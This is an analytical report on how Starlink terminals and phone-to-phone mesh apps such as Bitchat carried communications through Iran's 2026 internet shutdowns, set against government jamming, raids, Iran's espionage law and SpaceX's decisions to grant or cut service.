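SpaceX made Starlink available in Iran in 2022, during the protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death. The Iranian government had not licensed the service, and nobody could legally sell the terminals there, so people had to smuggle them in.

In January 2026 Ahmad Ahmadian, who runs Holistic Resilience, a non-profit that helps Iranians get around censorship, estimated that about 50,000 Starlink terminals were in the country and about half were in use. Aceto and colleagues also give a total of about 50,000, but this is weak confirmation because both figures probably come from the same small circle of activists. Network measurements can't check the figures, because Starlink traffic doesn't pass through Iranian networks and so the tools that track shutdowns can't detect it. Only SpaceX has an exact count, and the true number could easily be 40,000.

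Activist groups and black-market traders brought Starlink terminals into Iran through the United Arab Emirates, Iraqi Kurdistan, Armenia and Afghanistan, and Iranians abroad raised money to buy more. After the January protests, the US government smuggled in thousands of terminals, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Straits Times' *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces, Washington Post reports* (2026). A terminal cost more than $1,000 on the black market in January, about two months' pay for an average Iranian. To spread the cost, people with technical skills turned terminals into small hubs that shared the connection with others nearby.

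SpaceX appears to have waived its subscription fee in Iran from about 13 January. Neither the company nor the White House confirmed this to NPR, but Ahmadian said his group had checked with users in Iran. The waiver removed one reason for leaving existing terminals switched off, and Ahmadian expected some of the half that were idle to come online.

If each of 50,000 terminals served five to ten people, 250,000 to 500,000 Iranians had access, or 0.3% to 0.6% of a population of about 90 million. If only half the terminals were in use, the range falls to 125,000 to 250,000. Even with every terminal running, each would have had to serve 18 people to reach 1% of the population. Psiphon served 1.5 million people at the height of the June 2025 shutdown, three times the highest estimate here. Starlink kept working during a much more severe shutdown, but it had too few terminals to replace the national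 network.

### How so few links carried so much footage

Videos of body bags and grieving relatives reached the rest of the world despite the blackout that began on 8 January. Activists told NPR that many of the images had come out through Starlink. Nobody has counted how many did, and people with approved connections or travellers leaving the country could have got some of the footage out. But Starlink was almost the only fast connection ordinary people could use, so it very probably carried a large share.

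A single satellite terminal running all day could send about 1,000 one-minute videos, if each is 100 megabytes and the terminal uploads at 10 megabits per second, which works out to 80 seconds per video. A few hundred terminals could have sent every clip that protesters filmed, if the clips reached them. People can carry clips across a city on a phone or memory card to someone who has a connection.

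Sending footage out therefore requires far less access than ordinary communication. A family that wants to speak to relatives in Germany every evening needs regular use of a terminal, but someone who has filmed a shooting needs to reach one only once. Starlink could therefore defeat the government's attempt to hide the killings even though more than 99% of Iranians didn't have it.

### Jamming the signal

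Iran's first technical response was probably to interfere with GPS. GPS signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out (jamming) or replace them with stronger, false ones (spoofing). A terminal with a false position may look for satellites in the wrong part of the sky. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thought GPS interference was the likely cause of the trouble Starlink users reported in January. Such interference also disrupts the many phones, vehicles and aircraft that use GPS.

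SpaceX had already faced this problem in Ukraine, where both armies jam GPS along the front. Its engineers developed a way for terminals to calculate their position and the time from Starlink's own satellite signals. Volodymyr Stepanets, who has advised the Ukrainian military on Starlink, told Pultarova and Kim that the system works well once a user has installed new software. He believed that terminals in Iran were using it by January, but he based this on published reports and had no data from the terminals. A terminal that had been in storage for months might not have had the update.

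The other method is to jam Starlink's own signals. This is harder because the beam between a terminal and a satellite is very narrow. A jammer on the ground has to be close to the terminal and powerful enough to interfere with an antenna that points at the sky. Stepanets says that Russia's specialised jammers in Ukraine are large and expensive, and that each affects an area no more than about ten kilometres across, which is nearly 80 square kilometres. Tehran covers about 700 square kilometres, so jamming the whole city would take around a dozen jammers if they worked as well among tall buildings as in open country. Covering all of Iran would take more than 20,000.

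The reports from January are consistent with this. According to *Iran could be blocking Starlink during internet blackout* (Desmarais, 2026), Filterwatch concluded that mobile units were moving between neighbourhoods and that users in some parts of Tehran were losing up to 40% of their packets. Aceto and colleagues cite losses of up to 80% in some areas at times, with little or no effect elsewhere.

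When a packet goes missing, the sender has to transmit it again. At 40% loss, each packet takes 1.7 attempts on average, and at 80% it takes five. The slowdown is usually worse than this, because most internet software treats lost packets as a sign of congestion and reduces its speed. A short text message is only a few packets, so it gets through after a brief delay. A video call breaks up because resent packets arrive too late to be used. An uploaded video can still get through if the software keeps trying, though a clip that normally takes 80 seconds may take an hour or all night. Heavy jamming is therefore much better at stopping live broadcasts than at stopping recorded evidence from leaving the country.

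In January, jamming made Starlink poor or useless in parts of some Iranian cities, but tens of thousands of people elsewhere could still connect. This is consistent both with accounts that Iran was blocking Starlink and with accounts that it had failed to. Much of the evidence for both comes from Miaan Group, whose Filterwatch project is the source of the 40% figure. Amir Rashidi, the group's director of digital rights, told the *Guardian* on 10 January that connections were badly degraded. He later told NPR that the jamming was "neighborhood by neighborhood" and that Iran lacked the technology to stop Starlink.

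Reports that Iran used advanced Russian equipment are less convincing. Desmarais mentions the Krasukha-4, a mobile system that the US armed forces say can jam low-orbit satellites up to 300 kilometres away. Starlink's satellites are about 550 kilometres up, so on those figures the system couldn't reach them, although it might disrupt terminals on the ground. The Murmansk-BN, another system that Russia reportedly sent to Iran, jams shortwave radio, which uses frequencies hundreds of times lower than Starlink's. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research organisation, says Iran may have copied the Krasukha-4, but that there is no hard evidence of this.

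Iran's ability to disrupt Starlink may have changed since January. Iranian officials say they have systems to detect and disrupt terminals, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Kanchwala's *Iran Calls Starlink A ‘Tool Of War’*. In October 2026 Musk called Starlink the only system that nobody could jam or blow up, "at least for now", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Musk Accuses Ukraine of Violating Starlink's Terms of Service* (2026). Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and the losses reported in Tehran show that Musk's claim is too strong.

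### Searching for terminals

A terminal has to transmit, so the authorities can look for its radio signal. They can also look for the dish, which needs an open view of the sky. Iranians hid dishes on rooftops, and the authorities flew drones over houses to find them. Sharing a terminal increases the danger, because more people know where it is and they sometimes have to gather there. On 20 January, reports emerged that police had raided a villa outside Tehran and arrested fourteen young protesters who had met to use Starlink.

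The raids continued during the second shutdown. *Iran's Crackdown on Starlink Sellers Hits Rare Link to Internet* (Prinsloo and Newman, 2026) reports that police arrested 46 people and seized 139 terminals. In August, the head of the economic security police said officers had seized 997 terminals and detained 163 people in four months (TRT Haber, *İran polisi*).

Those 997 terminals are about 2% of the estimated 50,000. At that rate the police would need more than 16 years to collect the rest, even if no more arrived. The count excludes seizures by other agencies, such as the Intelligence Ministry, which said in March that it had confiscated a large number. The police found about six terminals for every person they detained, so they were probably catching dealers more often than households. Arresting dealers raises the price of terminals and makes new ones harder to find, but has little effect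 on those already installed. The searches may have had a larger effect by frightening owners into switching off their terminals, but nobody can measure that effect.

### What the 2025 law says

Press reports disagree about the punishment for using Starlink in Iran. Some give a maximum of two years in prison, while others say users face death. These reports concern an espionage law that parliament adopted on 28 September 2025. Iran Human Rights' *The “Law on Intensifying the Punishment for Espionage* (2026) contains a full English translation of the law.

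Article 5 deals with unlicensed satellite internet equipment and names Starlink as an example. It sets penalties by degree, which Iran's penal code ranks from eighth (the lightest) to first. Article 6 raises prison sentences by up to three degrees for offences committed in wartime or a security emergency, if the Supreme National Security Council has declared one. The table shows the sentences in years, both normally and after the largest possible increase.

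| Offence | Normal sentence | With the full wartime increase |
|---|---|---|
| Using, owning, buying, selling or importing a terminal for personal use | 6 months to 2 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Supplying or installing terminals, or importing them to distribute | 2 to 5 years | 15 to 25 years |
| Any of these acts in order to oppose the state or to spy | 5 to 10 years | More than 25 years |
| The same, by someone considered part of an enemy force | Death | Death |

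Article 5 imposes the death penalty only on someone who has a hostile purpose and is considered part of an enemy force, so owning a terminal is not in itself a capital offence. For others with a hostile purpose, it sets a prison sentence but allows graver charges, such as "enmity against God", which can also carry the death penalty. Pultarova and Kim exaggerate when they write that Iran treats the use of Starlink as espionage. But the courts have wide discretion over what counts as opposing the state, and the law sends these cases to special branches of the Revolutionary Courts, with shortened deadlines and detention before trial. Someone who used Starlink to send out protest videos has good reason to fear the heavier charges. Article 4 also criminalises sending images to media that the state lists as hostile. The normal sentence is two to five years, longer than for owning a terminal.

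Some of the confusion comes from earlier drafts. Iran Human Rights' *Increased Repression Under Shadow of War* describes a June 2025 bill with the same penalty, six months to two years, for all Starlink offences, including supplying terminals. The adopted law added heavier sentences for suppliers and for hostile purposes. Iran International's *New Iran law to up Starlink punishments* (2025) gives the correct penalties for personal use and spying, but still called the text a draft on 10 October, nine days after the Guardian Council approved it. Desmarais reports a sentence of up to ten years for importing more than ten terminals. The adopted text has no rule based on the number of terminals, although ten years is the normal maximum for acting against the state.

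Most reports also leave out Article 6, which raises the maximum penalty for using or possessing a terminal to 15 years if the council has declared that the article covers the war. In October 2026, after months of war, Kanchwala still gave the penalty as six months to two years.

### SpaceX's decisions to grant or cut service

Satellite internet gets around a shutdown only where the operator is willing to provide it. SpaceX can stop any terminal from connecting, while jammers and police can attack only the terminals near them. Stepanets says the company can switch off its beams over whole regions and reportedly does so over Russia and China. People there can't get online with smuggled Starlink terminals as Iranians do.

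Uganda's government got SpaceX to disable Starlink there. The service had no licence in Uganda, as in Iran, but some Ugandans used terminals from abroad. At the start of January 2026 SpaceX told the communications regulator that it had disabled service in the country, so the terminals were already not working when the government cut off the internet before the election of 15 January. SpaceX has sought licences across Africa and risked losing a market in Uganda. It has no lawful business at risk in Iran, and American policy favours keeping people there connected. This probably explains why SpaceX ended unlicensed service in Uganda but not in Iran.

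Criminal gangs along Myanmar's border with Thailand run compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. The compounds used Starlink when their other connections failed. In October 2025, SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. It did this remotely, and the total was two and a half times the number Iran's police reported seizing in four months. But a terminal's location doesn't reliably show who is using it. Myanmar had more internet shutdowns in 2025 than any other country, so some of the nearby terminals may have belonged to people with no other way to get online.

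Ukraine has depended on Starlink since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Musk ordered a cut in service that year while Ukrainian troops were retaking territory, according to a Reuters investigation. Aceto and colleagues cite the investigation as a warning about relying on one private company. Pultarova and Kim note that in early 2025 the Trump administration threatened to end Ukraine's access to Starlink while pressing its government to sign a minerals deal.

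In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced an allowlist of Starlink terminals because Russian troops had been using smuggled ones. Terminals that Ukraine had registered kept working, and others in the area lost service. This was far more precise than switching off a region, but it depended on users' willingness to register with their government. In Iran, such a list would be disastrous for users if the authorities obtained it.

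In October 2026, Ukrainian drones that used Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection at high speed. This disrupted Ukraine's air defences during daily Russian attacks. Ukrainian officials said nobody had warned them. SpaceX soon restored some service, but a limit of 100 miles per hour (160 km/h) remained for a time, according to *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026). On 24 October, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Starlink and Starshield were again working at the speeds Ukraine needed.

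Musk said SpaceX had closed a "loophole" that allowed Ukraine to use the civilian service for offensive drone strikes, in breach of its terms of use. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, replied that this was impossible. He said civilian terminals in Ukraine already stopped working above 70 to 90 km/h and did not work at all in Russia. Musk also said the US government controlled any changes to Starshield. Trump denied making the decision, while Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, according to ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026).

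The rule that SpaceX was enforcing is unclear. Musk said the civilian service was for "civilian or defensive use", but according to the terms on Starlink's website, it isn't intended for offensive or defensive weapons. Ukraine took days to get the service back, even though it is an American partner whose president could appeal to Congress and the White House, while an Iranian protester would have no one to appeal to.

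The US government has long tried to influence these decisions. Biden administration officials asked SpaceX to cut off Iranian-backed militias in Yemen and Lebanon and to switch on service in Iran and Ukraine, according to *Trump says it’s ‘possible’ Iran used Starlink to attack US forces* (Paoletto, 2026). The Trump administration asked Musk to keep Iranian protesters connected. Ahmadian, whose organisation depends on the service, told NPR he was always concerned that it "depends on the whims of one individual". He didn't think this was a major problem for Iranians in January, while Washington supported the protests.

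### Iran's complaint to the telecommunication union

Iran has also tried to stop Starlink through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. During the June 2025 war, Iran asked the ITU to ban the "unauthorized transmissions". The American delegation replied that smuggled terminals were a matter for Iran's border control and outside the ITU's remit.

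Iran's complaint has some legal basis. A terminal is a radio transmitter, and under the ITU's rules a transmitter generally needs a licence from the country it operates in. But the ITU can't switch off a satellite, so it relies on national governments to act against the networks they have registered with it.

Norway is one of the governments that registered Starlink. On 4 October 2026 Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador and handed over a protest note. An Iranian official said that decisions by the ITU's Radio Regulations Board obliged Norway to prevent unauthorised transmissions in Iran, according to PressTV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026). PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and this is Iran's own reading of the decisions. The official also complained that Norway had taken no effective action despite repeated requests, according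 to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026). Iran could protest to Norway more easily than to the United States, with which it was at war, but Norway doesn't operate the satellites. An American company does, and the American government was itself sending terminals to Iran.

### The dispute over Iranian military use

On 28 November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported, citing four people familiar with the operations, that Iran's forces had used Starlink against American troops early in the war. One person said that a classified update to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described Iran using Starlink to command its forces and oversee attack drones. American strikes had targeted Iran's usual communications, and Starlink served as a backup. The *Post* also reported that SpaceX had reached the same conclusion during the first week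 of the bombing, and that Musk was furious.

SpaceX called the story "patently false" and demanded a retraction, but the *Post* stood by it. SpaceX said neither its own information nor the Pentagon's contained any evidence of such use "because it never happened", according to *SpaceX demands Washington Post retraction over Iran Starlink report* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pentagon spokespeople denied knowing of any report on the subject to Hegseth's office, but did not deny that Iran had used Starlink. When a reporter asked about it, Trump said, "It's possible that they would, yeah."

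An Iranian foreign ministry spokesperson called captured terminals "lawful spoils" and said the authorities that seized them could decide how to use them, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran calls seized Starlink gear 'lawful spoils'* (2026). He neither confirmed nor denied military use.

The *Post*'s account is plausible but unproven. Iran had seized terminals and had a strong reason to use them while American aircraft were bombing its networks. But the paper's sources are anonymous, and nobody has published the classified update. SpaceX's denial is firmer than its evidence can support. The company can see where a terminal is and how much data it sends, but it can't always know who is using it, especially if it was smuggled in and its original owner is in prison. SpaceX apparently had trouble monitoring even a paying customer. According to the *Post*, Musk learned only in March that the US military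 had been flying attack drones with a cheaper Starshield plan meant for ground use.

If the report is true, Iran's armed forces also obtained terminals that the US government and activists sent to protesters. SpaceX could disable any terminal it knew the authorities had seized, but owners may be unable or afraid to report a seizure. Cutting off the whole country would end the military use but also disconnect the hundreds of thousands of people who may depend on the service. Daniel Schatz, a political scientist, told Paoletto that Washington has a responsibility to keep the technology from Iran's forces and to support the people who rely on it.

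### Satellites that connect directly to phones

A terminal is expensive, hard to smuggle and easy to spot from above. A satellite service that worked with ordinary phones would remove these problems. Starlink's Direct to Cell service uses satellites as mobile masts. Aceto and colleagues found no reports that it was available or used in Iran during the January shutdown.

A phone can reach a satellite only on frequencies that both can use. For Starlink's Direct to Cell service, SpaceX usually borrows frequencies from a mobile operator in each country, but Iran's operators are under state control and have no reason to lend theirs. SpaceX has also bought its own frequencies, but only phones with compatible chips can use them.

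Direct-to-phone satellite services operate under an experimental ITU rule, and regulators from Spain, Britain and the United States want the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference to adopt a permanent framework, according to *Regulators look to WRC-27 for direct-to-device rules* (de Looper, 2026). Iran will presumably argue for a rule that requires consent from the country receiving the signal.

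Even if SpaceX switched on its direct-to-phone service over Iran without permission, the connection would be much slower than a dish's. A phone transmits weakly and its small antenna picks up signals from every direction, so a jammer on the ground could also drown out the satellite more easily than it could with a dish. The service would be most useful for text messages. These would still let far more people tell relatives that they were alive or arrange to get a video to someone with a dish.

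## Offline messaging over phone-to-phone mesh networks

In a mesh network, devices pass messages directly to one another without a central operator. Phones can form one using Bluetooth, a short-range radio, so a message can cross a crowd without a mobile mast, a gateway or a satellite. Bitchat, which Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey launched in July 2025, is the app that has attracted the most attention. Tens of thousands of people downloaded it or a version of it during unrest in Nepal, Uganda, Iran and India, but there is much less evidence on how many used it to reach anyone.

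### One message through a crowd

If a protester posts "ambulance needed at the north gate" in Bitchat's public channel, the app puts the text in a packet with a unique identifier and a counter that limits how many times phones can pass it on. The app sends the packet by Bluetooth to the phones within range. Each phone checks the identifier and ignores the packet if it already has the message. Otherwise, it displays the message, lowers the counter by one and sends the packet to its own neighbours. The message can travel at most seven hops before the counter runs out, according to the app's documentation, *bitchat*.

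Bitchat encrypts private messages so that only the recipient's phone can read them, even though they may pass through strangers' phones. *Distributed Accountability in Democracy* (2025), a study that simulates protest networks, explains that Bitchat delivers a message directly if the recipient is within range and otherwise spreads it from phone to phone. To avoid sending the same messages repeatedly, phones exchange Bloom filters, which are compact summaries of the messages each one holds.

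If the recipient is out of reach, other phones can store the message and deliver it when the recipient's phone reconnects, according to a July 2025 feature list on TechSpot. People therefore extend the network by walking around, carrying stored messages across gaps too wide for Bluetooth. A message carried this way travels a kilometre in about 13 minutes. The sender may not know whether it will arrive in a few seconds or an hour.

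### Bitchat, Bridgefy, Briar and Meshtastic

Bitchat has several older alternatives. Bridgefy also relays messages between phones over Bluetooth. Briar can use Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and sends private messages only when the two people's phones can connect directly. Posts in its group forums can spread further, from one member to the next. Meshtastic users type messages on a phone linked to a small separate radio, which sends them using LoRa, a slow but long-range technology.

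| System | Reach of one link | What it can carry | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitchat | About 30 metres in a crowd | Text, photographs and short voice notes | None |
| Bridgefy | Up to about 100 metres in good conditions | Mainly text | None |
| Briar | The range of Bluetooth or local Wi-Fi | Text and images, faster over Wi-Fi | None, but Android phones only |
| Meshtastic | Often a kilometre or more | Short texts, at about one kilobit per second | A radio costing about $20 |

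Torpey gives Bitchat's range as 30 metres in *Jack Dorsey's Bitchat Sees Downloads Spike in Uganda Over Internet Shutdown Worries*. According to Everill (2026), in *Bitchat*, Dorsey has claimed a range of 300 metres, against about 100 for competitors. Dorsey's figure probably describes a relayed message rather than a single link, since seven hops of 30 metres come to 210 metres and slightly longer hops would make 300.

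Meshtastic reaches much further but is far slower. At one kilobit per second, a 200-character text takes nearly two seconds to send, and a small 100-kilobyte photograph would occupy the channel for more than ten minutes. People also have to buy a radio beforehand, whereas nearly everyone at a protest already carries a phone.

Two phones can exchange messages over a mesh network only if both have the same app. The American digital rights group EFF says that almost nobody has Briar installed and that it is difficult to use. It also says that an app that isn't widespread before a shutdown is even harder to spread once the shutdown starts. Android users can now send Bitchat's installation file directly to a nearby phone, but somebody in the group still needs to have it first.

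### How many phones a mesh needs

A simple model roughly estimates how many people must take part. Suppose phones running the same app are scattered at random over a large, flat area, and any two can exchange messages if they are within a distance *r* of each other. If there are *d* phones per square metre, each has on average *d* × π*r*² others within range. When this average is low, the phones form small, isolated groups. Percolation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such networks, shows that a connected group spanning the whole area first appears when the average reaches about 4.5.

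With a range of 30 metres, the circle around each phone covers about 2,830 square metres. Dividing 4.5 by that area gives roughly 1,600 active phones per square kilometre. In a city district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, 16% of them would need to run the app. In a crowd with one person per square metre, 0.16% would be enough. Doubling the range cuts the number of phones needed to a quarter.

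| Range of one link | Phones needed per square kilometre | Share of people in the district | Share of people in the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 14,300 | More than everyone | 1.4% |
| 30 metres | 1,600 | 16% | 0.16% |
| 100 metres | 143 | 1.4% | 0.014% |
| 1 kilometre (LoRa) | 1.4 | 0.014% | Not applicable |

The model assumes that phones stay still, no wall or body blocks a signal, every phone within range connects perfectly and everyone keeps the app running. Conditions in real cities are less favourable because people cluster in thick-walled buildings separated by empty streets. Even in the model, a large connected group appears only at 4.5 neighbours per phone, and many phones are still outside it. About twice that density would connect nearly everyone.

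The model also doesn't include the limit on hops. Seven hops of 30 metres can carry a message at most 210 metres, so it would stop after a few streets even if an unbroken chain of phones crossed the whole city. However, phones can store messages, so people who move around can carry them between groups that are separate in the model. A sparse network can therefore still deliver some messages, but slowly and unpredictably.

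A crowd of 10,000 people in a square 100 metres across needs only about 16 phones with the app, or a few more to allow for people at the edges. Covering Tehran's 700 square kilometres would take 1.1 million. Phone meshes are therefore much better suited to protests than to contacting relatives across a city.

LoRa radios work better across a whole city. With a range of one kilometre, about 1,000 of them would reach the threshold across Tehran and cost around $20,000. But the radios in any one neighbourhood would share a channel that carries only about 30 short messages a minute, including relayed copies. A city-wide LoRa network could serve an organised group or pass on emergency warnings, but it couldn't replace WhatsApp.

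### When the crowd is too dense or too thin

A crowd can also have too many phones for a mesh, because they all share the same radio frequencies. When two nearby phones transmit at once, their signals can collide, and both phones then have to try again. In *Amigo*, Inyangson, Radway and colleagues (2025) simulated this for crowds of about 100 phones, each sending one short message a minute for an hour. The simulations used Wi-Fi Direct, which is faster than Bluetooth, with a range of 10 metres. The researchers based the crowds' movements partly on a protest guide that Hong Kong demonstrators wrote in 2019.

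Researchers compared ways of spreading messages. In the simplest, flooding, phones that meet exchange everything they have stored. In the researchers' own method, phones in the same three-metre square choose a leader every five minutes, and only the leaders exchange messages with other squares. The table gives the share of messages that arrived.

| Type of crowd | Flooding | Local leaders |
|---|---|---|
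| People standing still | 100% | 100% |
| Gathering in an area the size of a city block | 100% | 100% |
| Human chain, with people two metres apart | 100% | 99.9% |
| March | 87% | 73% |
| People building a barricade | 27% | 2.5% |
| People facing a police line | 3.3% | 0.6% |

Protesters most urgently need to warn one another at the barricade and the police line, but delivery was worst there because people were often ten metres or more apart. At one person per 100 square metres, a phone with a range of ten metres has about three others within reach, which is below the threshold of 4.5.

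In the dense crowds, flooding delivered every message, but the 100 stationary phones made more than 420 million transmissions to deliver about 6,000 messages, or roughly 70,000 per message. Only 21% of the transmissions got through. Bloom filters raised that to 31% but barely reduced the traffic. The researchers describe these percentages as end-to-end delivery rates, but they very probably count individual transmissions, because the final results show every message arriving. Local leaders also delivered every message, with about a thirtieth of the traffic.

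In the densest protest crowds, where each person has about 0.2 square metres, around 1,600 people stand within ten metres of any phone, compared with 100 in the simulation. The researchers expect the network to collapse even more severely in such crowds, but they couldn't test this because a single run with 250 phones took a week on a powerful computer. The mesh may work better if only a small share of the crowd uses it. The researchers did not test Bitchat itself, so their results are a warning about the general method.

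### Downloads during protests and shutdowns

Download counts are the most widely reported evidence on mesh apps. The table compares four of them.

| Place and date | Downloads | Source of the count | State of the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, 8 September 2025 | About 48,000 of Bitchat in one day | A Bitchat developer | Working, with 26 platforms blocked |
| Uganda, 1 to 14 January 2026 | More than 28,000 of Bitchat | The research firm Apptopia | Cut on 13 January |
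| Iran, three days in early January 2026 | More than 72,000 of Noghteha, an Iranian version of Bitchat | The app statistics site AppBrain | Cut on the evening of 8 January |
| India, seven days to 24 July 2026 | About 65,000 of Bitchat | The research firm Appfigures | Mobile data cut around a protest in Delhi |

The Nepalese figure is the least reliable. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitchat Mesh App Defies India Cybercrime Notice After Protesters Use It* attributes it to Calle, a pseudonymous developer of Bitchat's Android version. Calle also said that hundreds of thousands of Ugandans, about 1% of the population, had installed the app. That would be around half a million people, more than fifteen times the Apptopia count given in *Ugandans, Iranians turn to Dorsey's messaging app Bitchat in web crackdowns* (Varghese, Singh and Soni, 2026). Any copies shared between friends' phones, which app stores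 can't count, probably explain little of the difference, because the internet was still working when Calle made the claim.

The dates of the Iranian figure are also doubtful. Aceto and colleagues give them as 8 to 10 January, but by late on 8 January almost nobody in Iran could have reached an app store. Bitcoin Magazine dates more than 70,000 downloads to the three days before the full shutdown, which is much more plausible. Iran International, an opposition satellite television channel that broadcasts into Iran, had promoted the app, so Iranians could hear about it without the internet, but most had to download it while they still had a connection.

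Uganda's downloads also came mostly before the cut. In late December, the opposition leader Bobi Wine urged his supporters to install Bitchat because he expected a shutdown. People who download a mesh app in advance may never experience a shutdown, or may spend it at home with nobody else in range. If all 72,000 Noghteha users had been in Tehran with the app open, there would have been about 100 per square kilometre, a sixteenth of the number needed to form a connected network at a range of 30 metres, whereas a few hundred of them in one public square would have been more than enough.

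In Nepal, the government had blocked social media without cutting the internet. Bitchat can also send messages online, through public servers called Nostr relays, so some Nepalis may have used it simply as a messaging app that the government hadn't blocked. Torpey writes that protesters used Bitchat's mesh to organise the marches that brought down the government, but gives no evidence of how many messages travelled by Bluetooth.

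The figures for India are hard to reconcile. Another research firm, Sensor Tower, counted more than 91,000 Indian downloads in five days and over 330,000 daily users at the peak, according to Bitcoin Magazine. Daily users could outnumber new downloads by more than three to one only if most already had the app, got it from another phone or lived outside India. Appfigures recorded only 27 Indian downloads in the preceding 23 days, so earlier users are an unlikely explanation. The daily figure may cover the whole world, or it may be a poor estimate.

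### Evidence that messages arrived

The tools that track shutdowns can't detect messages that pass directly between phones, so the evidence on actual use comes from people who were there. For one of the few academic studies, *Collective Information Security in Large-Scale Urban Protests* (2021), Albrecht, Jensen and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had taken part in Hong Kong's protests of 2019 and 2020. News reports had described a surge in Bridgefy downloads there, and most interviewees had heard of the app, but none had used it successfully, and one said, "It just doesn't work."

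Although Hong Kong's government hadn't cut the internet, the crowds were so large that they often overloaded mobile networks. When this happened, protesters sent ordinary text messages, looked for Wi-Fi or used hand signals. Arms circling the head, for instance, meant people at the front needed helmets. Interviewees who had never been on the front line thought Bridgefy was more widely used than those with front-line experience did, perhaps because they relied more on news reports.

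Inyangson and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that Bridgefy couldn't handle the number of protesters. They may be right, but the interviews as published don't show why the app failed. Too few users nearby or a badly designed app would have produced the same complaint.

Accounts from Delhi are more encouraging. On 23 July 2026, India's government suspended mobile internet within 1.5 kilometres of Jantar Mantar, where students were protesting over exam irregularities. For *Cost of Access*, Azim interviewed students who had used Bitchat, Bridgefy and Briar. One said they could exchange short messages with people nearby, check where friends were and report which side the police were on. Others described sending photographs, voice notes and directions to injured people.

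These accounts are good evidence that some messages arrived, but not of how many failed, and people who succeeded are probably more willing to talk about it. Some messages may also have travelled over Wi-Fi, because the order applied only to mobile internet. The setting suited a mesh unusually well, because the crowd was dense and students had installed the apps beforehand. One student told Azim that the network becomes truly useful only when enough people with the app are physically present.

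The evidence for Iran is much thinner. EFF says Bitchat was "used with some success" during the January shutdown but gives no examples. Varghese and colleagues report that use more than tripled in Iran but don't give a starting figure. The National (2026) reported another rise in downloads and use during the second shutdown in March. Iranians needed a mesh more than people in Delhi or Hong Kong did, because in January the government also cut text messages and many phone calls. In most shutdowns people can still call or text, which is simpler than using a mesh and reaches much further.

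### Security flaws and the developers' replies

A mesh app passes messages through the phones of strangers, some of whom may be police officers. Users therefore depend on the app to encrypt messages and confirm who sent them. Researchers have found serious flaws in both Bridgefy and Bitchat.

Bridgefy's developers promoted the app for use at protests. *Mesh Messaging in Large-scale Protests* (Albrecht, Blasco and colleagues, 2021), an analysis first reported in August 2020, found that an attacker could work out who was talking to whom, read their messages and impersonate any user. A single specially made message could shut down the whole network. According to Private Internet Access' *The privacy perils of using a mesh network*, Bridgefy replied that its security had been "appropriate for a small startup", but not for the scale the app had reached. It then adopted the encryption protocol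 of Signal, a messaging app with a strong reputation for security.

Albrecht, Eikenberg and Paterson showed in *Breaking Bridgefy, again* (2022) that an attacker could still read private messages, with about a 50% chance of success, because of how Bridgefy used Signal's protocol, though the protocol itself was sound. An attacker could also still track users, impersonate the senders of public messages and disable phones with a single message. Bridgefy's developers said they had fixed the flaw that exposed private messages in August 2021, three months after the researchers reported it. The researchers asked about the other problems in February 2022, but when they published, it was still unclear what Bridgefy had fixed. They advised people to avoid the app until its developers committed to regular public audits.

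The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports tools against censorship, later paid for an outside security review that Bridgefy had requested. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2023) describes the review, which took place in December 2022 and January 2023. The audit is an improvement, but the researchers had called for regular audits, and a single one can't cover later changes to the app.

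Bitchat had similar problems when it launched. Everill reports that the security researcher Alex Radocea found weak identity checks, which could let an attacker pose as a trusted contact. Other researchers reported further critical flaws within weeks, according to Aceto and colleagues. The developers warned users that the app had not had an independent security audit and was unsuitable for highly sensitive purposes, but protesters in Iran and Uganda had such purposes.

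The developers have since become more open about the app's limits. In July 2025 they listed "no persistent identifiers" as a feature. According to the documentation in circulation in August 2026, each phone uses a lasting identifier on the mesh, which nearby radios can observe. Police with a Bluetooth receiver at two protests might therefore recognise the same phone at both, even if they couldn't read its messages. The documentation also says that stored messages have weaker protection than live conversations, so someone who later obtains the encryption keys may be able to read old ones.

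The Iranian activist Nariman Gharib developed Noghteha and released it without government or private funding. Its code is closed, unlike Bitchat's, so outsiders can't easily check whether it has the same flaws or new ones. Checking is even harder during a shutdown, because people get apps from friends or unfamiliar websites and can't go online to confirm that a copy is genuine. Ziya Sadr, a former political prisoner in Iran, has warned of fake download links and compromised versions of protest apps.

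Unreliable delivery can also weaken security. The Hong Kong protesters' main fear was that police would arrest a friend and read the group's messages on the seized phone, so they removed arrested members from their groups as quickly as possible. On a mesh, every remaining phone must then receive the instruction to change the group's encryption keys. In the simulations by Inyangson and colleagues, a cheap phone could calculate the new keys in less than 26 milliseconds. But at marches and blockades, some phones never received the messages they needed, which would leave their owners unable to follow the conversation.

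### Uganda's claim to have blocked Bitchat

In early January 2026, the head of Uganda's communications regulator warned that the country had experts who could block Bitchat. A Ugandan IT task force later claimed to have done so by stopping the app's Bluetooth traffic. Aceto and colleagues found no technical details or independent confirmation of this.

A nationwide block on Bluetooth messaging is improbable. Messages go directly from one phone to another, without passing through equipment that a mobile operator controls. To stop them, the authorities would have to jam the frequencies from close to the phones, which they could do at one protest but not across a country. Jamming would also disrupt Wi-Fi in the area.

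Uganda could more easily have blocked downloads of Bitchat or interfered with the part that uses the internet than blocked its phone-to-phone mesh. The internet shutdown on 13 January would have stopped the app's online channels anyway. Someone who opened the app at home and found no other users could easily have concluded that the government had blocked it.
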